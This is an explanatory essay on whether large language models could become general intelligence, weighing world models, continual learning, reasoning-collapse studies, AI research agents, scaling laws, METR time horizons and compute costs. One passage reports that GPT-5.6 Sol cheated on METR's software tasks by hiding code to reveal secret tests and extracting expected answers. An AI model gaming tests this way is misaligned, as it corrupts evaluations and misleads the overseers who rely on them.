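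This does not yet provide a world model in LeCun's sense, because nothing in it depends on what the system does. For that, the predictor also receives an action, such as turning the steering wheel ten degrees. If *s*ₜ is the representation of the situation at time *t* and *a*ₜ the action, the predictor computes

*s*ₜ₊₁ = P(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

A planner can then calculate where many possible sequences of actions would lead and choose the one that ends closest to the goal. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s using models taken from physics, but a JEPA has to learn its model from data.

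Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of Meta's main test of the idea, from June 2025. Meta trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video of robots at work. Given a picture of the desired result, the network could direct robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and put down objects, although Meta had collected no data from those robots. This is good evidence that training on video helps a machine act, but moving objects around a table is far from human-level intelligence.

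LeCun also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody knows how to train a system to plan at several levels at once. For example, to get from a New York office to Paris, a person has to reach the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means standing up. No one plans the whole trip as a sequence of muscle movements. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, calls today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", according to the newsletter Transformer. World models are therefore a promising rival approach, but they have not yet overtaken LLMs at anything close to general intelligence.

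It is also unclear how far LLMs lack world models. Transformer describes two experiments with contrasting results. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules. The model came to represent the board in its internal activity and used that representation to choose moves. In a later study, researchers trained transformers to give driving directions in New York City. The directions were almost flawless, but the map the researchers recovered from the network contained impossible streets. A network can evidently build a world model from sequences of tokens, but it can also predict very well with a bad one. The second possibility is worrying because a bad map may cause trouble only in rare situations, such as when a road is closed.

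In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), LeCun describes a world model as something trained to predict what will happen next. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote to simulate guards in a maze game also made such predictions, although they were written rather than trained. But the game had simple, fixed rules. It is much harder to write a program that predicts how a kitchen will look after a toddler has been in it, and a network that has learned from video should do better there.

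LeCun's own remarks suggest that the gap need not be permanent. When Fridman asked whether an LLM could handle high-level planning, such as booking the flight, on top of a JEPA that deals with physical reality, LeCun answered "Sure". He objects to combining vision and language too early, because the system then relies on language to make up for poor vision, but expects combining them later to be "a winner". Meta has already connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM to answer questions about videos. If LeCun is right, a system that includes an LLM might understand the physical world, even though an LLM on its own will not.

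### Learning on the job

An LLM's parameters don't change after training, so it needs a written reminder of a mistake that a new employee would usually remember. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, considers this lack of continual learning a major obstacle to AGI. He compares it to a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt and then leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. No student learns to play this way, though the instructions may become excellent.

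Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. He argues that LLMs learn to imitate what people have written, when they should learn from experience what happens when they act. Optimists can't easily dismiss him as an enemy of scaling, because he wrote the "Bitter Lesson", which Transformer summarizes as the observation that general, brute-force computation usually works better than copying human thinking.

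Reinforcement learning partly answers Sutton's objection, since the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But this learning happens before release and mostly on tasks whose answers can be checked. Transformer points out that people also learn in ambiguous situations, where it is hard to tell which action led to the result, and that models still struggle to do this.

The usual reply to Patel is that notes may be enough. A lawyer who takes over a case also starts by reading the file, and a long context window can hold a very large file. Using its own notes, Astra got through most levels of unfamiliar games. The reply is stronger for facts and explicit rules than for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as knowing when a client is about to lose patience. It also assumes that the model will apply the right note at the right time.

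Developers could also keep training the model on records of its work. However, neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A model that learned from one customer's files might also reveal them to another, unless the company kept a separate copy of the model for each customer. These problems are serious but not unique to LLMs. A JEPA would also have to learn new things without forgetting old ones, so anyone who considers forgetting unsolvable should be equally pessimistic about LeCun's machines.

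More scaling will leave the parameters frozen, although it can help a model use its notes. If notes aren't enough, changing the recipe therefore seems the natural remedy. The memory scores from Hendrycks and colleagues don't show whether notes are enough, because their scoring rules discount outside notes.

### Learning from a few examples

Transformer's article on scaling reports that its writer needed 50 hours of supervised practice to get a Florida driving licence. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 40 miles per hour, 50 hours is 2,000 miles, so Waymo's system has had 100,000 times as much practice on real roads alone. LeCun similarly argues that LLMs can pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours like a teenager or to load a dishwasher like a ten-year-old.

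Some critics conclude that an LLM is a large collection of fixed skills. They argue that training on a huge amount of data has given it many abilities, but not the general ability to learn new ones quickly.

The comparison with the teenager leaves out most of her training. She has spent 17 years watching things move, and evolution prepared her brain for it. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot video because it had already learned from a million hours of other video. Similarly, after pretraining, LLMs can often learn a new format or a made-up spelling rule from a few examples in the context window. A fairer measure is how much *extra* experience a trained model needs to learn a new skill. By that measure, Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, where it usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline. Waymo's system is not an LLM, so the amount of data it needs is evidence about machine learning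 in general.

How much this gap matters also depends on the definition of AGI. ARC Prize's definition requires learning as efficiently as a person, while the Forecasting Research Institute's requires only that a system do the work at an acceptable cost. A model that learns inefficiently could still meet the second definition, because a company can use an enormous amount of data to teach it accounting and then run a million copies, whereas every human accountant has to train for years. But for some work, little data exists. A tax law that passed last week has no history of cases, and a small firm may have handled only a dozen complaints. A system that needs many examples to learn would fail at such work, however much money its developers spent.

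Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world". If he is right, people learn some things efficiently because they have built-in expectations about faces, objects and other people. Developers might give an LLM similar expectations through training, so this evidence, too, is far from showing that the gap is permanent.

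### Problems unlike the training data

Chollet's main objection to LLMs is that they do well where their training data are dense and poorly elsewhere. His benchmark ARC-AGI-2 tests this with puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers helps little.

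Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen from about 3% to about 95%, so the early scores did not prove that LLMs cannot deal with new rules. But the puzzles share a format, and developers can generate millions of practice puzzles in that format. The example pairs also let a solver check a guess before submitting it, which people facing a new problem at work usually can't do. A high score shows that a model can find an unfamiliar rule when the general kind of rule is already familiar.

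Results after the format changed support this cautious reading. Models that could solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles failed almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games when they came out, and Astra did well on them only months later. Developers may have trained for the new format, or models may have become better at handling novelty in general. Testing models on the day a benchmark is released, when nobody outside its design team has seen the format, could show which explanation is right. Chollet's objection still holds if scores on each new benchmark start near zero and rise only later, but it weakens if first-day scores rise from one benchmark to the next.

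*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests models on problems that a computer generates at random, so they are almost certainly new to the model. "OOD" stands for *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the training data. Each problem has a hidden formula made of many short terms. The model receives all the terms up to some point, along with 32 rows of new data, and must work out which of 220 possible terms comes next. To do this, it has to calculate what the known terms contribute to each row, cancel that contribution and find the term that explains the rest.

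With 15 known terms, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 10 problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6. Guessing would rarely have produced one correct answer, so novelty alone did not make the models fail. With 127 known terms, each model solved 3 out of 100 problems, and with 255, Sol solved 1 out of 100 and Opus solved none. The added terms made the calculation longer but no less familiar.

### Long chains of reasoning

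The best-known evidence that LLMs fail at long reasoning comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). The researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. Two of these were the Towers of Hanoi and River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without anyone being left in the wrong company. A program checked each move. The researchers examined 25 attempts at each level of difficulty and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to about 64,000 tokens per attempt.

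On easy puzzles, models without written reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, but on hard puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi did not help, even though they then only had to follow instructions. In that puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made around 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve. In River Crossing, it failed after about four moves.

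In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) showed that Apple had made a serious mistake by marking models as failing when they did not solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short to save space. When he asked for a program to print the Tower of Hanoi moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, although he admits that he ran too few trials for a reliable statistic.

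The point about impossible puzzles is decisive, but the one about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the 255 moves needed to solve the Towers of Hanoi with eight disks take about 2,550 tokens. That is far below the limit, yet most models were already failing at eight disks. A correct program doesn't prove much either, because textbooks are full of programs for this puzzle.

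In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time to remove the problem of length, but the model still began to fail the Towers of Hanoi at around eight disks. Two copies of it working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without end. On River Crossing, the researchers used only solvable versions, and the model solved some with 100 pairs. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Apple was thus partly right about the Towers of Hanoi and largely wrong about River Crossing.

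Newer models still show the effect. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy was high on easy versions and often fell by more than 50% beyond some threshold of difficulty. They take such sudden drops as a sign of "brittle, heuristic reasoning", because they expect a model that followed an algorithm to get worse gradually.

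That inference is doubtful for the Towers of Hanoi, where each added disk doubles the number of moves. Imagine a system that follows the algorithm perfectly except for a random slip on one move in a thousand. With *n* disks it succeeds with probability

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1),

which is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and less than 2% for twelve. A small, constant error rate is enough to produce a collapse. What needs explaining is why the error rate isn't lower, and Apple's finding that models write less on harder puzzles may be a better clue than the shape of the curve.

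Koplow and colleagues also tested models that could run code. With 255 known terms, Opus went from 0 correct answers out of 100 to 49 out of 50. Sol went from 1 out of 100 to 44 of the 46 it completed, with four others stopped by server errors. To check that running the code made the difference, the researchers let two small models solve one step with code, then stopped them from running code on the next. The models could still read their successful program and its output and revise their answer three times, but their accuracy stayed below 1%.

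People use tools for such work too. The 255-term problem involves roughly 4,000 small checks, which a patient person could do on paper, although writing a program would be more sensible. A sceptic can fairly reply that the model's written reasoning serves the same purpose as paper, and that the model makes far too many mistakes in it. Marcus could credit this success to explicit symbols, as he did with Astra's notes, but here too the LLM wrote the symbols. The experiment supports Marcus's view of LLMs on their own, but it is evidence against any claim that a system built on one cannot carry out long, exact calculations.

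Changes in training have helped as well. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests models on logic puzzles. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none, while the best model tested solved 27% when asked directly. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many at its highest reasoning setting as with reasoning switched off, although 35% of the requests at that setting failed before producing an answer. These figures are from March 2026 and do not cover Astra. Reinforcement learning has evidently improved this ability a great deal in under two years, which would not have happened if the gap were permanent.

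### Judging what is worth finding out

It is easier to test whether a model can solve a problem than whether it can decide which problems matter. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net. He said more data make the mesh finer but always leave holes, and he thinks truly new ideas fall through them. His company adds symbolic reasoning to LLMs, and in a demonstration its system proposed a material with overlapping scales like a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when two Transformer journalists gave it the same task, and scientists had published such designs for decades. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about whether either system is original.

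Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, designed a better test. They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers. One concerned the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model, additional computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

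The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people fixed only one bug in the harness. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called a huge leap. Both finished with more than half their credit unspent. The agents could also ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but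 mixed them with trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

This resembles Patel's complaint about notes. The agents kept a research log and had the criticism in front of them, but did not change their approach. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the data went against them.

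Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and each had already answered the question in his own way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper, are both sceptical about scaling, so they were not neutral either. The study had no human control group working for six days, although the agents left time unused, which suggests that the deadline did not limit them. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

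Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Sakana's AI Scientist submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. The main conference of a leading language-technology association accepted another paper, from the company Intology. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because companies don't have to report their rejections and reviewers disagree a lot. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

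The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to dismiss. Astra did very well on FrontierMath's hardest problems, and in September OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Koplow and colleagues cite the result as a sign that reasoning models can go beyond their training data to some extent. If experts confirm the proof, it will be very hard to maintain that LLMs can only repeat what they have read. But mathematicians had already posed the problem, and a proof is either valid or not. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment, by contrast, had to decide what to measure, how much evidence was enough and when to give up, and no program could check those decisions.

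Better reviewing might help close this gap. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, just as they now use tests for code. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't say whether their AI reviewers could do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have judged both correctly. An easy way to find out would be to give the same reviewers a mix of strong and weak papers.

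### What would show that a gap is permanent

If someone has credence *c* that anything built on an LLM will permanently lack at least one ability necessary for AGI, their credence that LLMs will ever become AGI can be at most 1 − *c*. To put the probability below 0.1% on these grounds alone, they must be more than 99.9% sure that such an ability exists.

They don't have to be that sure about any single ability, because doubts about several abilities combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six gaps has a 68% chance of being permanent, and that they are independent. Then the chance that none is permanent is 0.32⁶, or about 0.1%. But the gaps are probably not independent. A model that kept learning after release might also need fewer examples and make better use of a reviewer's criticism, so a single discovery could close several gaps. And 68% is a high estimate for each gap,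 given that ARC-AGI-2 scores have risen from 3% to 95% and a code interpreter can turn almost complete failure into almost complete success.

To show that a gap is permanent, a sceptic would first need a task that people can do and LLM-based systems can't, even with the same tools. Scores on the task would have to stay low even as models grew, and after developers had trained them for it directly, let their parameters keep changing and added other components. Several independent teams would have to try, since one team's failure might only reflect a lack of skill or money.

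Even then, the record would cover only the modifications people had tried. To judge the rest, the sceptic needs a theory of why LLMs fail that is precise enough to predict which modifications will not work. If such a theory made a series of surprising predictions that came true, a probability near zero would be reasonable. LeCun's account of what text leaves out comes closest to such a theory, but it predicts failure for models trained only on text and allows that a combination could succeed.

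The success of a rival design would not prove that LLMs can't become AGI either. If a robot with a JEPA learned to run a household next year, that would show that LeCun's approach works, but leave open whether an LLM could learn the same things from the same videos. Engineers could also connect an LLM to a JEPA, as Meta has already done with V-JEPA 2.

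## Weighing the evidence from scaling

Nobody has a theory of why LLMs should reach AGI. Optimists rely instead on a record of models improving as developers spent more on them, often at a rate that researchers could predict. To lead to AGI, this improvement has to continue at an affordable price and produce the abilities that AGI requires.

### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and found that the loss at the end of pretraining roughly follows

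L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, the average of −log *p* that pretraining lowers. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word follows "She ordered a". A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The researchers chose the constants A, B, α and β to fit their measurements.

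The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice on a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so the second model takes 100 times as much to train. Its perplexity is 6.1, down from 6.9, with a floor of 5.4. Each further hundredfold increase in computation would again remove about half of the remaining excess loss. Both camps can therefore cite the law, since it predicts that larger models will keep improving and that each improvement will take far more computation than the last.

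In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, found a mistake in the fit. They reconstructed the data by reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot in a published graph. The original team's software had stopped searching for the best constants too early, and rounding β to 0.28 had made the fit worse. With the corrected constants, the loss in the example falls from 1.97 to 1.89, above a floor of 1.82. The original prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is slightly below the corrected floor. The floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the difference may not mean much, but it shows how uncertain the long-run limit is.

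Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, and the corrected fit still supports this advice, with a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirms it.

### Why a lower loss doesn't tell us what a model can do

A model that reached the floor would predict text as well as anything could, including the next step of a new proof. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, thinks such a model could automate most cognitive work. He may be right, but the average loss is a poor measure of how close a model is to automating that work, because hard steps make up so little of the text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step of an argument, and a better model raises its probability from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by only ln 50 / 10,000, or about 0.0004. Patel's essay,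 an imagined debate between a believer and a sceptic, also includes the point that models already predict the next token better than people do. Matching people on this measure was evidently not enough for AGI.

Researchers have tried to predict test scores from loss, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or got worse as the loss improved. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data looked better.

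Some of the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the answers, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes. Steady progress on each step of a task can look like a breakthrough when only a perfect answer counts. If a task has 20 steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right will pass 12% of the time, and one that gets 99% right will pass 82% of the time.

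Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from C, the computation used in training. For accuracy Q, corrected for lucky guesses, they used

−log Q = A/C^α,

with different constants for each test. They fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. On twelve tests, the predictions were wrong by two percentage points on average.

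That is impressive, but a long way from predicting AGI. Krajewski and colleagues left out models that scored barely better than chance, so their method needs smaller models that already have some of the ability in question. Their formula also assumes that accuracy approaches 100% with unlimited computation, so it can't be used as evidence for that. A factor of 6.7 is also small compared with the hundredfold increases between early generations of GPT.

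*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding that makes sense of both results. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss have equal abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ, but it may be hard to predict what those abilities will be. This gives some support to OpenAI's description of perplexity as a rough IQ, at least for comparing models trained on the same text. We can't infer from it what loss a model would need to run a research project.

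### From pretraining to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have relied less on larger pretraining runs and more on reinforcement learning and written reasoning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from late 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate these two sources of progress by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built on Sonnet 3.6. Reinforcement learning made the model somewhat better at a given length of reasoning, but most of the gain came from its new ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

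Reinforcement learning has its own scaling law. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and found that the share they solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the share solved at the start, C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and M is the amount of computation that produces half of the possible gain. B determines how steep the curve is. A, the most important constant here, is the ceiling that R approaches as training continues. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and used it to predict the second half closely.

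The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, and larger models also had higher ceilings. A sceptic who saw the first curve flatten and concluded that LLMs could go no further would have been misled by a rounding problem.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. A model that solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training might only make such rare successes common. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by counting how many problems a model could solve, before and after training, when given 1,024 attempts at each. Usually, especially in mathematics, the trained model solved more problems with a single attempt but fewer with 1,024.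 But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, one trained model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

The same researchers also compared solution methods. The trained model used fewer methods per question, but 12.7% of its answers followed a method that the original had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. The original might have found these methods with more attempts. The experiments also used models with 12 and 14 billion parameters and only 200 training steps, so they are weak evidence about what much longer training does for the largest models.

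Whether these gains count as scaling depends on which training methods a person included when they bet on it. Someone who bet in 2022 on larger models trained only to predict text could not fairly count the reasoning models as a win, though a bet on larger models made today can include reinforcement learning.

The Chinchilla law keeps the method fixed and varies only size and data, so it is evidence about larger models made by the same method. A graph of the best model at each date also reflects the new ideas that developers found. Anyone who extends the line assumes that new ideas will keep arriving about as fast as before. Such graphs support a forecast about modified successors better than one about scaling alone.

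### How long a task a model can complete

The most influential graph of this kind is METR's graph of time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent should complete at a given success rate. METR first times experts on a large set of mostly software tasks. Then it runs each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

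P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time, *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can do half of all jobs that take a person that long.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, calculates from METR's revised data that growth has since sped up to about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

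The recent values are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its upper limit. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

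GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and it extracted source code containing an expected answer (METR, 2026). Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such runs. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of what Sol can do.

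In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evidence. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

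These results limit what the graph can show about AGI. Lee points out that the original tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while people at work often have to find out what needs doing and may disagree about whether the result is good. Reinforcement learning also helps least with this kind of work. The horizon could therefore reach a year for one kind of work and stay at a few hours for another.

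Epoch AI's Capabilities Index depends less on any one set of tasks, because it combines many benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together from the known scores. This lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and the index can keep rising after models have mastered an old one. But it can't show whether progress extends to work that no benchmark covers.

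### Data, and what more reinforcement learning would cost

Under the Chinchilla law, using 10,000 times as much computation efficiently requires 100 times as much text. In 2023, Patel's imaginary sceptic made this the main argument against scaling. By a rough estimate, training an AI that could write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would require about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, around 100,000 times as much good text as seemed to be available. The sceptic concluded that scaling would fail unless models could generate useful training material themselves.

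Reinforcement learning now eases the shortage of training data to some extent by training models on their own attempts, but the shortage remains where no program can check the answers. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gives the example of psychotherapy, which is almost never recorded because sessions are private. The estimate of 10³⁵ operations was also very loose, and it assumed that models would get there by pretraining alone.

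Ord calculated how much computation further gains from reinforcement learning would take. He started with two graphs OpenAI had published of o1's scores on a mathematics competition. Letting the model reason 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much computation. Results for o3 and GPT-5 fitted the same pattern.

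Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the improvement from one early GPT generation to the next, each of which used about 100 times as much pretraining as the last. Earlier studies had estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times as much reasoning for the same improvement. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as reasoning does, so it would take about 1,000² = 1,000,000 times as much computation.

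Developers could afford the first millionfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. Ord estimates that it no more than doubled the total cost of training. But by July 2025, xAI seemed to be using as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. From that point, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5, and increasing it a millionfold multiplies the total by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million. xAI had used a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. A millionfold increase would require five data centres of that size for each of those GPUs, and five years' worth of the world's electricity.

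Bouchard uses this calculation to support a probability below 1 in 1,000 for AGI by the end of 2032, and adds that users might not even notice the improvement from all this electricity. But Ord's calculation is for a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which users did notice. He also expected that one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 might still be affordable, so the large gains of 2026 don't refute him.

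Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) answers that the factor of 10,000 is based on limited data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axis of one version of the graph, and each line had only a few points. Better methods can also make reinforcement learning more productive. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe gained more than twice as much as a common older one from each tenfold increase in computation, although the experiments were on a much smaller scale than o1.

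If the slope were doubled, reinforcement learning would need only as many powers of ten as longer reasoning, so a GPT-sized gain would take 1,000 times as much computation instead of a million. Starting from equal spending on pretraining and reinforcement learning, that would multiply the total by about 500, which is still extremely expensive, but cheaper chips and better methods could cover part of the increase over a decade. Ord's argument is therefore good evidence against getting much further by reinforcement learning alone with the methods of 2025. To reach Bouchard's probability, one would also have to rule out better methods, more pretraining and longer reasoning.

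### Chips and the price of long reasoning

Ord emphasizes that a company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. If each improvement requires ten times as many tokens, an AGI might exist but be too expensive to use. The question about 2036 allows a system to cost at most five times as much as human labour, so the cost of reasoning could decide the answer.

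The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly so far, and Epoch AI estimates the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, for instance, one model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and another needed about 5 million in December. The later model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also reports a rapid fall, but warns that much of the progress on benchmarks came from more expensive models. Epoch AI adds that cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the price of real work may be falling more slowly.

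Total spending on a task can also rise because the task is larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that recent progress probably doesn't come mainly from an unsustainable increase in reasoning. In another post, Redwood Research estimates that running a model on a task at its 50% time horizon costs about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks got longer. Half the attempts fail, so the cost per success is at least 6%, plus whatever a company pays someone to find the failures. That is still well below the limit in the 2036 question, at least for software.

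A shortage of chips could still slow progress. Epoch AI expects that demand for agents with long context windows may soon exceed the supply of computing power and raise the price of the best models. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models. If an AGI needed about as much memory as those models, there would be enough hardware to run many copies, and the shortage would be in computation for experiments and larger training runs.

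### Whether LLMs could help find what they lack

If larger models aren't enough to reach AGI, somebody has to find a better method, and LLMs might speed up the search. They could do this without being AGI themselves, so a sceptic can't rule it out just by pointing to what they lack.

Early in November 2026, METR released a heavily redacted study which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. This could be true even if models can't design a useful test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers spend 60% of their time on engineering and 40% on deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest, the work takes 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 of the original time, so it goes 2.2 times as fast. Even instant engineering would only make it 2.5 times as fast. A much larger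 speedup would require models with better judgement, which the agents in the NeurIPS experiment lacked.

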